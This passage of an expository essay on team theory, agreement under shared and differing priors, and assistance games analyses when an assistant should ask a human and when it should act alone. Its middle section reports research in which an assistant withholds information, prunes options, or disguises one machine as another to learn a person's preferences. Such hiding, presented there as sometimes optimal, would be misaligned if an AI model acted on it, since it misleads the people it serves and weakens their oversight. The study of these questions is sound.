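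The agents do better if A runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. H still says no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0. The four equally likely states then give +3, −1, 0 and +5, an average of 7/4. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal policy pair. The table compares it with some alternatives, each with H's best reply:

| What A does | What H answers | Expected payoff |
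|---|---|---|
| Runs legacy code, discards modern code | never asked | 0.5 |
| Asks about legacy code, discards modern code | yes on 1.0, no on 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Always asks | no on 1.0, yes on 2.0 | 1 |
| Runs legacy code, asks about modern code | no on 1.0, yes on 2.0 | 1.75 |

If the agents could pool what they know, they would run the code only in the two states where it works, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

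### Before and after the agents look

Before observing anything, the two agents rank all these joint policies in the same order, because both agents have the same payoffs and give every state a probability of ¼.

Their observations change those probabilities. H rules out one row of the payoff table, and A rules out one column. Here is what each agent then expects from running the code, before learning anything from the other:

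| State | Actual payoff | H expects | A expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, legacy code | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Version 1.0, modern code | −5 | −1 | 0 |
| Version 2.0, legacy code | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Version 2.0, modern code | +5 | +2 | 0 |

In the state with version 1.0 and legacy code, H wants to stop and A wants to run the code, even though both would receive the same payoff from running it. H is right to fear a crash given what H knows, and A is right that running legacy code has a good payoff on average.

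All three columns average 0.5, so neither agent is too optimistic or too pessimistic overall. Their disagreements cancel out across the four states, which is why they could agree before looking. Even when they agree after looking, they can choose badly. With version 2.0 and legacy code, both expect to gain from running the code, and both lose 1.

The agents can also come to disagree about whole policies. Suppose the version is 1.0 and the code is modern, and A could either always ask or ask only about legacy code. H now values the first policy at 0 and the second at 1.5, because only the second lets H say yes to legacy code. A values the first at 2.5 and the second at 0, because only the first gives modern code a chance to run.

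The optimal pair of policies holds up better. On version 1.0, H would say no if A asked about code whose kind H doesn't know, but H still approves of A's rule of running legacy code without asking. H expects a payoff of 1.5 from that rule and 0 if A always asks. On version 2.0, H would rather A discarded legacy code, because it always fails on that version. A can't act on this preference because it doesn't know the version, and it runs the code because it expects a payoff of +1.

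Economists call a pair like this a team. Radner (2018) defines a team in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. Team theory lies between the study of individual choice and game theory. Marschak (1955) proposed studying these simple organisations in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* as a first step towards a general science of organisation, and he and Radner developed the mathematics in papers such as *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak 1955).

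Team theory is the study of which decision rules are best given who knows what, and of how to allocate decisions and information among the members. In the file-deletion game, a perfect exchange of information would raise the expected payoff from 1.75 to 2, so the exchange is worthwhile only if it uses up less than 0.25 of the payoff per game. A team in which A always asks would gain 0.75 by changing only its rule, with no exchange of information beyond the question itself.

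### Who should decide

Garber and colleagues prove that if H knows everything relevant that A knows, there is an optimal policy pair in which A always asks. If A knows everything relevant that H knows, there is one in which A never asks. In both cases, one agent's observations are redundant, meaning they add nothing about the state to what the other agent has already observed.

The better-informed agent can work out what the other would do with less information, and can do the same thing or something better. If A could see the version number as well as the code, it could run the code exactly when it works and get the full expected payoff of 2 without asking. If H could see the code as well as the version number, A could always ask, and the expected payoff would again be 2. The better-informed agent doesn't need to know everything. If neither agent could tell whether the disk was about to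 fail, the one who knew more about the other matters could still decide alone.

Garber and colleagues apply an earlier theorem to show that giving either agent more information can never lower the best expected payoff. However, A does not necessarily ask more often as H learns more, or less often as A itself learns more.

To show this for H, they add a third version of the operating system, 1.1, and two new kinds of code, here X and Y. All six combinations are equally likely, and A knows the kind of code:

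| | Code X | Code Y |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that H sees only the first digit of the version number. If the digit is 1, H can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. The average payoff from running the code is then −0.5 with code X and −1 with code Y, so H says no regardless of what the question implies about the code. If the digit is 2, H says yes. A does best to ask with either kind of code, because asking gives an average payoff of 1, while running the code without asking gives 2/3 with X and 1/3 with Y.

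If H can see the whole version number, H says no on version 1.0 and yes on the other two in the new optimal pair. A asks about code Y, and asking now averages (0 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2. A runs code X without asking, because that averages (1 − 2 + 3)/3 = 2/3, whereas asking would average (0 − 2 + 3)/3 = 1/3. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, and A asks half as often.

A stops asking about X because H's answers are now wrong for X. On version 1.0, the right answer is yes for X and no for Y, and on version 1.1 the answers are reversed. H hears only that A is asking, so H can give only one answer for each version. More is at stake with Y, so the agents use the question only for Y. If A could also tell H the kind of code, it could ask every time, and the expected payoff would rise further to 5/3.

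A less-informed A may also ask less often. In another example from the paper, A can try to fix all the bugs in H's program. If H is a novice, the attempt is worth +2, +3 or +4 when the program has few, some or many bugs. If H is an expert, it is worth −4, −1 or +2. Only H knows whether H is a novice or an expert. An A that can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs asks H in the first two cases and goes ahead in the third. The pair then never makes a mistake and averages 11/6.

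If A can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few bugs. Otherwise it goes ahead, and loses 1 when an expert's program has some bugs. Its average payoff is 5/3. If A always asked, the average would be 3/2, because H would turn down the helpful repairs along with the harmful ones.

These examples show that such reversals are possible, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise outside constructed games. Garber and colleagues also prove that finding an optimal policy pair is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large game. Real agents may therefore settle for suboptimal policies.

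### What a question tells H

When A asks a question in the optimal pair for the original game, H can also infer that the code is modern, because H knows that A runs legacy code without asking. H's expectation then falls from −1 to −5 on version 1.0 and rises from +2 to +5 on version 2.0. H would give the same answers without this inference, so the pair would still reach 7/4.

Other pairs can lose heavily if H ignores it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot, A, that is about to take an item from a high shelf. A's sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound. H supervises from the floor and can't see the bracket, but knows how much each possible outcome matters. For an H who cares about accidents, the attempt is worth +430 with a sound bracket and −840 with a broken one. Asking lowers both agents' payoff by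 100.

H assigns a probability of 0.3 to the bracket being broken, so H expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 from the attempt. If H doesn't treat A's question as evidence, H will say yes. A can predict this and has no reason to give up 100 to ask. So A goes ahead with a bracket it knows is broken, with an expected loss of 840 for both agents. This happens even though they have the same goal, A knows about the danger, and H has the power to stop the attempt.

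The failure disappears if both understand that A asks only when the bracket is broken. H then says no, and the pair loses 100 instead of 840. A doesn't know how much H cares about accidents, but asking is worthwhile if A thinks the chance that H would say no is above about 12% (100/840). This threshold doesn't depend on how likely H thought a broken bracket was beforehand, because H learns from the question that the bracket is broken. An H who ignored the question would say no only if the probability of a broken bracket were above about 34%.

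Tong shows that over many rounds, an H who starts out too trusting can learn about the danger anyway, but only by having accidents. If H responds to a question only from the following round on, A can also accept the loss from asking once without success, so that H is warned for later rounds. Tong's calculations for repeated play compare this with never asking and don't establish the best policy overall.

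### How the agents can come to agree

The most direct remedy is to pool information. Once H tells A the version and A tells H the kind of code, both know the state and assign the same payoff to running the code. Pooling also works when the combined information leaves some uncertainty, because two agents who start with the same probabilities, learn the same facts and revise their probabilities in the same way must arrive at the same expectations.

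They may not have to exchange the facts to agree. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) restates the theorem in terms of expectations, which makes it easy to apply to payoffs.

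Suppose the computer runs version 1.0 and the code is legacy. H announces an expected payoff of −1 from running the code, and A announces +1. H would have announced +2 on version 2.0, so A can infer that the version is 1.0. A would have announced 0 for modern code, so H can infer that the code is legacy. Both then revise their expectation to +3. Their disagreement couldn't become common knowledge, because hearing each other's expectations removed it.

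Let C be the smallest set of states that both agents commonly know to contain the true one. Suppose both agents' expectations are common knowledge. H would then have the same expectation after any observation possible within C, so the average payoff over C must equal that expectation. By the same reasoning, the average over C equals A's expectation. Because the agents have the same prior, there is only one average over C, so their expectations are equal.

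The theorem also has requirements that its short statement omits. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) lists four assumptions in Aumann's proof, including common knowledge of which prior the agents share and common knowledge that each agent updates it in the standard way. If H had no idea how A had arrived at "+1", H could conclude nothing from it.

### Agreement without good decisions

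Agents can agree about the value of every option and still leave useful information unshared. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) construct such games in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*. In a small version, H and A each see a random digit and must name the last digit of the sum. Both get 0.99 for a right answer, or 1 if that answer is 0.

Knowing one digit doesn't help an agent predict the last digit of the sum, so each agent values naming 0 at 0.1 and naming any other digit at 0.099. They agree completely, and telling each other their preferred answers changes nothing. They name 0 and earn 0.1 on average. If one agent told the other its digit, they would earn about 0.99.

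Agents who exchange only their preferred actions can also briefly agree and then disagree. In the file-deletion game with version 2.0 and legacy code, both first say "run". A infers from H's answer that the version is 2.0, realises that the code will fail, and changes its answer to "stop". Bedaywi and colleagues therefore distinguish a first agreement from a lasting one, where no further exchange of preferred actions could change either agent's mind.

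Lasting agreement guarantees some minimum payoff, but it can take a long time to reach. In another game, H and A each see a number from 1 to 100, and they have to say whether the two numbers are equal or one apart. The probabilities are set so that an agent who sees 1 or 100 thinks the numbers are probably equal, while an agent who sees any other number thinks they probably differ. If both see 50, both say "different". This tells them only that neither number is 1 or 100, which narrows the range to 2 to 99. The range keeps narrowing this way until the 50th round, when both say "equal". They could have settled the question at once by each saying whether its number was odd or even.

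Bedaywi and colleagues also show how to find better conversations than these. They prove that whenever some short conversation would lead to a good decision, a computer can take a reasonable time to find one that is almost as good. The length of the conversation it finds doesn't depend on how many different things the agents might have seen, but it can grow exponentially with the length of the shortest good conversation. They give evidence that no fast method can avoid this growth if it must always find perfect decisions.

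### When the agents start from different probabilities

Pooling information and announcing expectations both work because the agents share a prior. Suppose instead that they have different priors, the computer is locked, and nobody can see its version number. Both agents know the code is legacy code. H gives version 2.0 a probability of 0.9, and A gives it 0.4. If p is the probability of version 2.0, running the code is worth 3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p. That is −0.6 to H and 1.4 to A, so H wants to stop and A wants to run the code.

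A and H can tell each other these numbers and still disagree. A knows that H has no evidence about the version beyond what A already has, so A learns nothing from hearing "−0.6", and H learns nothing from hearing "1.4". Their disagreement becomes common knowledge but doesn't change.

With different priors, the agents also no longer agree before looking. In the original game, the policy of A always asking is worth 2p, and the policy of A asking only about legacy code is worth 1.5(1 − p). H values them at 1.8 and 0.15, so H prefers that A always ask. A values them at 0.8 and 0.9, so A prefers to ask only about legacy code. Garber and colleagues assume a common prior and leave differing priors to future work.

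Some differences in belief don't affect a choice. With the locked computer, both agents would run the code as long as each gave version 2.0 a probability below 0.75, even if one said 0.1 and the other 0.7. *Logic, Co-ordination and the Envelope of our Beliefs* (Parikh, 2023) studies agents who share utilities but not beliefs, and measures the distance between their beliefs relative to particular actions. By this kind of measure, two agents can be close on one issue and far apart on another.

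Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication agreement can require when the agents don't share a prior. Suppose N agents have to bring their expectations to within ε of each other on each of M tasks. In the worst case they need to exchange at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, however rational they are and however fast they can compute. Doubling the number of tasks doubles this bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. For H and A with a single task, only the required precision matters, and each additional decimal place costs about the same amount.

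For some kinds of conversation, Nayebi proves a higher bound that also grows with the distance between the priors. One way to measure that distance is to add up the absolute differences between the probabilities the agents give each state. For the locked computer, it is |0.1 − 0.6| + |0.9 − 0.4| = 1. In one class of conversations, the bound contains this distance multiplied by the number of possible states, so a disagreement about a world with many possible states can take far more communication to resolve than one about a world with few.

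Nayebi also describes a procedure for reaching agreement. The agents exchange messages until some common prior fits all their current beliefs, and then they reason from that prior. This relies on the agents learning something from the messages, but H and A have no private evidence about the locked computer, so talking wouldn't give them a reason to bring their probabilities together. They would have to adopt a common prior for some other reason, or find out which version the computer runs. If they unlocked it and saw version 1.0, both would value running the code at +3, whatever their initial probabilities.

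## An assistant that withholds information from a person whose goal it shares

Pooling what they knew helped both agents in the file-deletion game, but Emmons and colleagues prove that A sometimes has to hide information from an H whose goal it shares. In some games, every optimal policy pair includes actions by A that let H see less, even though another action would have the same effect on the world and let H see more.

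### Why free information should help

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Suppose a person, H, can plant rice, which yields 10 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, or millet, which yields 4 in either. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Without a forecast, H plants rice and expects 5. With a free and perfect forecast, H plants rice before wet years and millet before dry ones, and expects (10 + 4)/2 = 7.

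An agent that looks before choosing can pick the best option for each possible result, while an agent that doesn't look has to pick a single option to cover them all. Looking is never worse, because the agent could still choose that same option whatever it sees. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an early version of this argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

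The proof assumes that looking changes only what the agent knows. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography, but would prefer the biography after reading a plot summary that names the villain. Other agents may also react to the fact that someone has looked. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives the example of two competing manufacturers whose product costs nothing to make and sells for 12 minus their total output. If they choose their outputs simultaneously, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one of them can see the other's output before choosing, the other makes 6 units. The better-informed manufacturer then does best to make 3, and earns only 9.

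H and A share a goal, and Garber and colleagues showed that extra information can't lower the best payoff available to such a pair. This seems to imply that A should always let H see as much as possible.

### A goal that only H knows

Emmons and colleagues study this question in assistance games. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard version. The person, H, and the assistant, A, receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), which depends on the state, their two actions and a parameter θ that represents what H wants. H knows θ from the start, while A knows only how probable each value of θ is. H knows those probabilities too. If H wants coffee, A is rewarded when H gets coffee, and doesn't want any itself.

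Because A has to learn θ, H may give up some reward now to teach A. In an example from the same paper, H makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and A then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to H and a staple 0.48. If H considered only its own two items, it would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A might then infer that H strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If H makes one of each, it loses 0.04, but A can infer that H is almost indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50.

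In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant in this way to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. When a person broke one block off a wall that the assistant had built too high, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other surplus blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove an incentive to deceive, because the assistant's reward depends on the person's real goal and not on the person's rating of its work.

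### What counts as interference

Emmons and colleagues allow each agent to see only part of the world. Their definition of interference relies on comparing how informative signals are. Signal A is less informative than signal B if someone who had only B could produce A, perhaps with the help of a coin toss. For example, "warm" is less informative than a thermometer reading of 23 degrees, because someone who has the reading can report "warm", but someone told only "warm" can't recover the reading. According to a theorem by Blackwell, which *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) restates, a single rational agent does at least as well with the more informative signal in every decision problem.

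An action by A interferes with H's observations if A has another action that affects the next state and the immediate reward in the same way but gives H a more informative signal. The requirement of equal effects excludes ordinary trade-offs. If A turns off a lamp to save power, for example, it isn't interfering in this sense, even if H can now see less.

A often has good reason to reveal bad news. In one example, A tries to install CUDA, a software package for running programs on graphics processors, on a machine with logging turned off. The installation works half the time. H can then run an experiment, which gives both agents +1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't, or do nothing and get 0. Without a log, the experiment has an expected payoff of −0.5, so H does nothing. If A turns logging on, H runs the experiment only after a success, and the expected payoff rises to 0.5. Emmons and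 colleagues prove that if H can work out everything A observes from H's own observations, there is always an optimal policy pair in which A takes no interfering actions.

### A shorter list

The result changes when A knows something that H doesn't. Suppose H wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA and asks the computer which are available. Only A knows which versions are compatible with the other software on the machine, and A can remove any versions from the list before H sees it. H then picks a version, and both agents get a payoff of 1 if it is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

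A does best by removing every incompatible version from the list. H can then pick anything left and succeed, as long as at least one version is both available and compatible. With the full list, H would have to guess, and would succeed about 53% of the time if all combinations with at least one workable version are equally likely. Showing the full list is A's only action that doesn't interfere, and it gives H no information about compatibility, so every optimal policy pair in this game includes interference.

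H doesn't need to know about the removals. It can treat the list as unaltered and still pick a version that works.

If A could send messages, it could leave the list alone and name a compatible version. Emmons and colleagues prove that when A has a free and unlimited channel to H, some optimal policy pair contains no interfering actions. They still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and H may not understand them.

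### Judging the whole policy

The short list seems to contradict Good's theorem because the definition of interference compares single actions. If H knows only that A removed versions 3 and 7, H has lost information. But if H also knows that A removes exactly the incompatible versions, H learns that every version on the short list will work, which H could not have learned from the full list. The full list instead shows which incompatible versions are available. Nobody could produce either list from the other, so neither is less informative.

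*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the evidence A gets from H's action also depends on H's entire policy, including what H would have done with other goals.

Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for policies. A's policy interferes if A could follow another policy that has the same effects on the world and on rewards but gives more information about the state to an H who knows which policy A follows. They prove that every assistance game has at least one optimal policy pair in which A's policy does not interfere.

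The proof resembles Good's. It starts with an optimal pair in which A's policy interferes, and replaces that policy with the more informative one. H can turn the better signal back into the worse one, for instance by ignoring some details, and then act as before. The new pair therefore earns as much as the old one. These replacements might never end, so the full proof uses an optimal policy that leaves H with the least uncertainty about the state.

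By this definition, A can interfere by doing nothing. Suppose A knows that a door is locked. If A tried the handle where H could see, the door would stay shut, but H would learn that it was locked. If A walks past the door instead, it withholds this information.

### A disguised choice

A may also hide information from H to learn what H wants. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, H chooses one of two machines for a computing job. Each machine is built around either general-purpose processors (CPUs) or graphics processors (GPUs), and the CPUs come from AMD or Intel. H gets a reward of 1 for a machine it likes. Later, A chooses between a CPU machine and a GPU machine for H, and both get 10 if A picks the type H prefers.

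Suppose the first choice is between two machines with CPUs of different brands, and A initially considers each of H's possible preferences equally likely. If A shows the machines as they are, H picks its favourite brand and gets 1. A learns nothing about H's view of GPUs, so it has to guess in the later choice and gets 10 half the time. The expected total is 6.

A can instead make one of the CPU machines look like a GPU machine. H's choice then reveals which type H prefers. H gets its favourite brand only half the time, but A chooses correctly later, so the expected total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

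The agents could also reach 10.5 without a disguise if H used its choice as a code, picking the left machine if it prefers GPUs and the right one if it prefers CPUs. This is the non-interfering optimal pair that the theorem guarantees. But H would have to ignore its own taste in CPUs, and A would have to know the code, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible. If H simply picks the machine with the higher immediate reward, A's best response is to use the disguise. The disguise is also interference under the policy definition, since H learns less about the machines even if it knows A's policy.

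Letting A send messages doesn't solve the problem, because H has the information that A lacks. If H could answer a question about GPUs without penalty, the total would be 11. Emmons and colleagues prove that when messages in both directions carry no penalty, some optimal policy pair involves no interference of either kind, and H can take its observations at face value and choose by immediate reward. They point out that asking is reasonable before a single decision but cumbersome when A has many to make. In this example, asking is better than the disguise only if the penalty for answering is less than 0.5.

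### Easier decisions for an H who makes mistakes

A may have a reason to interfere even when both agents see exactly the same things, if H makes mistakes. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model of error, in which H chooses an option a with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected reward of a)

The number β measures how reliably H chooses. At β = 0, H is equally likely to pick any option, and when β is large, H almost always picks the best one. With two options whose expected rewards differ by Δ, H picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). At β = 1, this is about 73% for a difference of 1, 98% for a difference of 4 and 99.9% for a difference of 7. In this model, people therefore make more mistakes when less is at stake.

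In their example, H has to run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A can show H the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which setting is better. An H who never makes mistakes gets 4 on average from either. At β = 1, the results are:

| What A shows | H's chance of choosing correctly | Expected reward |
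|---|---|---|
| Full page | 73% if the better setting is worth 1, 99.9% if it is worth 7 | 3.862 |
| Summary | 98% | 3.928 |

The summary is better because H can't tell when little is at stake, and so chooses almost as carefully then as when much is at stake. Letting the agents communicate wouldn't help, since neither has anything to tell the other. Emmons and colleagues also suggest that H is more likely to misread the longer page, but the calculation doesn't include length. The whole effect comes from the assumption that H's accuracy depends on what H thinks is at stake.

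Perhaps surprisingly, the full page is better in this example when H makes many mistakes (β below about 0.77). At β = 0.25, it gives 3.26 and the summary gives 2.92, because a careless H benefits from learning that 7 is at stake. Emmons and colleagues prove that for any single decision, extra information does no harm if β is small enough. If the information reveals only how much better the best option is, and never changes which option is best, withholding it is better once β is large enough. In the example, the gain from withholding is at most about 0.09 out of 4, and it shrinks towards zero as H approaches perfect accuracy.

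### How much to hide

A can pass on what it knows by hiding an item from H, but this may also stop H from using what H knows. Emmons and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated game with five products. Each product has two scores, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum to both agents. H sees the first score of every product, while A sees the second score of some. A hides a fixed number of products, and H chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann model, using only the scores H sees. A's best policy is to hide the products with the lowest second scores, counting any second score it can't see as 0.5.

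The experiment ran 30,000 trials for each setting. When A could see two second scores and H chose almost at random, A did best to hide four products and so make the choice itself. As H became more reliable, hiding that many began to reduce the reward, because it wasted H's information. When A could see no second scores, each additional hidden product lowered the reward. Hiding products helped more when A could see more of the second scores.

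For an H who always picks the highest score it sees, the average rewards can be calculated exactly:

| Number of products A hides | A sees no second scores | A sees two | A sees all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

A should hide one product when it sees two scores, and two or three when it sees all five. If A could instead tell H all five second scores, H could pick the best product every time and the average would be 1.48. In this game, hiding products recovers more than half of the possible gain but is still a poor substitute for telling H the scores. Emmons and colleagues tested only this game, with a simulated H, and left experiments with people to future work.

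### When H would object

If the agents follow an optimal policy pair, the person has no reason to object to the assistant's policy of withholding information, because before the game starts both agents value that pair equally and neither values any other pair more. They can disagree if the person evaluates the assistant's behaviour differently from how the assistant does.

Suppose only two versions of CUDA are available. If compatible, the new one is worth 2 and the old one is worth 1. At least one is compatible, and the three possible cases are equally likely. A removes any incompatible version from the list. H notices that the new version is missing, but doesn't treat this as evidence that it is incompatible. H still thinks each version has a ⅔ chance of working, so H values the full list at 4/3 and the short one at ⅔. A knows that H would pick the new version from the full list and get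 nothing, so A values the full list at 0 and the short one at 1. They disagree because H predicts A's policy incorrectly. If H knew why A removes versions, H would prefer the short list too.

With the disguised machines, H might object because it counts only the immediate reward, as an agent with a discount factor of 0 would. It then values the honest display at 1 and the disguise at 0.5, while A values the honest display at 6 and the disguise at 10.5. An H who also counted the later reward would welcome the disguise. But if H takes the display literally and picks what looks like a GPU machine, it has a false belief about what it is getting. Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" instead of "deception" because an H who knows A's policy can still assign correct probabilities to the possible states. That reason doesn't apply to an H who is unaware of the disguise.

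In the example with the two settings, the agents disagree if H overestimates its own accuracy. Suppose the full page also contains a tip worth 0.05. An H who expects to make no mistakes values the full page at 4.05 and the summary at 4. At β = 1, A values the full page at 3.91 and the summary at 3.93, so it would rather show the summary. An H who knew its own error rate would also ask for the summary.

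An observer can't tell from the hiding alone whether A shares H's goal, since an opponent may have equally good reasons to push H into a choice that reveals what H wants. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) tests this kind of influence in a game of hide-and-seek, with a robot as the seeker. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future AI systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. In the example with two versions of CUDA, if H always used the override to restore the missing version without asking why A had removed it, the average payoff would fall from 5/3 to 4/3. If A also gave its reason, H would not want to restore the version.

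## Same goal, different expectations of what the partner will do

H and A now know the same facts about the world. Both know every payoff and that they always receive the same one, and each knows that the other knows this. They differ only in the probabilities each assigns to what the other will do, but that difference is enough for one of them to value a means that the other does not.

Suppose the two agents are camped at the mouth of a foggy valley. Staying in camp is worth 5 to both. If they go in, they lose sight of each other, and each has to choose the high or low path alone. They get 10 if both take the high path, 0 if both take the low one, and −2 if they take different paths. Delays don't matter.

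An agent that gives its partner a probability q of taking the high path, and takes it too, values entering at

10q − 2(1 − q) = 12q − 2

This is more than 5 if q is above 7/12, or about 0.583. Let q be 0.5 for H and 0.9 for A:

| | H | A |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the partner takes the high path | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Value of entering the valley | 4 | 8.8 |
| Value of staying in camp | 5 | 5 |

If a locked gate blocks the valley, A would give up to 3.8 for the key, and H would give nothing. H makes the same kind of forecast as it did on the 2022 grid, where it learned alongside a partner that moved at random.

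In fact they would do well in the valley. The low path is worth −2q to an agent, so the high path is better whenever q is above 1/7. Both agents would therefore take the high path and get 10. If H decides to stay because of its mistaken forecast, each agent gets 5 less.

H's forecast is also hard to defend if H thinks A is rational, because A would then take the low path only if A believed the chance of H taking the high path was below 1/7. So H must suspect either that A thinks H is that unlikely to take the high path or that A makes mistakes.

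If A sees H choose to enter the valley, A can infer that H means to take the high path, because the low path yields at most 0 and H could have had 5 by staying in camp. H can foresee that inference and enter with confidence. Game theorists call this forward induction. It helps H only if H expects A to reason this way, and it doesn't help if someone else sends them both into the valley.

### Forecasts that are correct and still bad

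In a Nash equilibrium, each agent correctly predicts how the other will act and chooses its best response. The valley has three equilibria. In the first, both agents take the high path. In the second, both take the low path, because an agent that switched alone would lower the payoff from 0 to −2. In the third, each agent takes the high path with probability 1/7, and the average payoff is about −0.29.

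Two agents who both expect "both low" agree completely about means. They value the valley at 0 and neither wants the key.

Garrido-Merchán proves that the loss in such an equilibrium can be arbitrarily large. Suppose both agents get 0 if both choose low, K if both choose high, and −P if they differ. "Both low" is an equilibrium for any positive P, however large K is. The proof shows that this bad equilibrium exists, but not that the agents would stay in it if they were slightly unsure of each other's choice. An agent prefers high as soon as the probability q it assigns to its partner choosing high is above P/(K + 2P). With K = 100 and P = 1, a probability of 1% is enough. The threshold stays below ½ however large P is, so an agent that has no idea what its partner will do, and gives both choices equal odds, chooses high.

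With three options, that is no longer true. Claus and Boutilier described a "penalty game" in 1998, which *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses to test learning methods. Both agents get the number in the table, where k is 0 or a penalty:

| | A plays a | A plays b | A plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| H plays a | k | 0 | 10 |
| H plays b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
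| H plays c | 10 | 0 | k |

*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the game has two best equilibria, one where H plays a and A plays c, and one where they play the reverse. Wanting 10 doesn't determine which part H should play. If H thinks A is equally likely to play any of the three actions, a and c each have an expected payoff of (10 + k)/3 and b has an expected payoff of 2/3, so H plays b when k is below −8. If A does the same, they each get 2.

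The problem remains even without a tie between the best pairs. In Garrido-Merchán's version, both agents get 10, 6 or 4 if they both choose option 0, 1 or 2 respectively. They each lose 20 if one chooses 0 and the other 1, and get nothing for any other mismatch. Against a partner that chooses at random, the three options have average payoffs of about −3.3, −4.7 and 1.3. An agent learning beside a partner that is still experimenting therefore drifts towards option 2, even though both choosing it is the worst of the three equilibria. It would prefer option 0 only if it thought its partner had more than about a 55% chance of choosing it, assuming the other two options are equally likely.

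One family of remedies makes learners optimistic, so they judge an option by something closer to its best result than its average. Two optimists in this version choose option 0 and get 10. But in Claus and Boutilier's original game, optimists would rate a and c equally. If k = −100 and each tossed a coin to choose between a and c, they would average −45.

Improving one step at a time can also end in the wrong place. Claus and Boutilier's "climbing game" has these common payoffs:

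| | A plays a | A plays b | A plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| H plays a | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| H plays b | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| H plays c | 11 | −30 | 0 |

If each agent starts by treating its partner as random, H plays a and A plays c, and they get 5. A then sees what H does and moves to b, which raises the payoff to 6. H moves to b as well, and they get 7. From there, neither agent can reach the best pair alone. If only one of them moves towards it, they get −30.

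### Asking what "we" should do

It seems obvious that H and A should take the high path, but this is surprisingly hard to derive from the usual account of rational choice. Adding 2 to every payoff in the valley changes neither agent's choice of path and gives 12 if both go high, 2 if both go low and 0 if they choose differently. Game theorists call this kind of game Hi-Lo. H should choose high if A will, but A will choose high if A expects H to, which depends on what A thinks H expects of A, and so on. H's reason for choosing high therefore always depends on a further expectation. Going low together also meets the same standard as going high together, because in both cases each agent's choice is the best response to the other's.

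Robert Sugden's *Thinking as a Team* (1993) and Michael Bacharach's *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006) propose that people in this position use team reasoning. Each person asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what my partner will do?", then picks out the best joint policy and carries out their own part. In Hi-Lo, this leads both to choose high. Team reasoning treats the pair as the one choosing, but it doesn't change the payoffs. This matters here because H and A already have the same payoffs, so making them care more about each other would change nothing.

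Team reasoning still relies partly on forecasts. Bacharach allowed for partners who may or may not reason as team members. Suppose A reasons this way with probability w and otherwise picks a path at random. A then takes the high path with probability w + (1 − w)/2, and H should enter the valley if w is above 1/6. If A would otherwise take the low path, w has to be above 7/12, the same threshold as before. Sugden also held that team members need some assurance that the others are reasoning the same way.

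Critics reply that ordinary individual reasoning is enough if people start by imagining a naive partner. Someone who expects their partner to toss a coin should take the high path, which is worth 4, compared with −1 for the low path. Someone who expects their partner to have reasoned this far should also take the high path, and neither person has to think in terms of "we". This explanation makes an assumption about how people begin their reasoning, while team reasoning makes one about whether they see the choice as their own or the group's. Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested both explanations in 2010 with two experiments in which people tried to match a stranger's choice. One experiment favoured team reasoning and the other favoured the rival explanation, so people may use either, depending on the situation.

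Neither theory chooses between equally good pairs. In the penalty game, "we should get 10" leaves open which agent plays a.

### How forecasts come apart

Two agents can start with the same forecast and acquire different ones through experience. In the left-or-right game, Boutilier has each agent count its partner's past moves and treat the proportions as probabilities. Both start as if they had seen one move of each kind, so they choose at random. If they meet on the left, each expects left from then on, and they keep meeting there.

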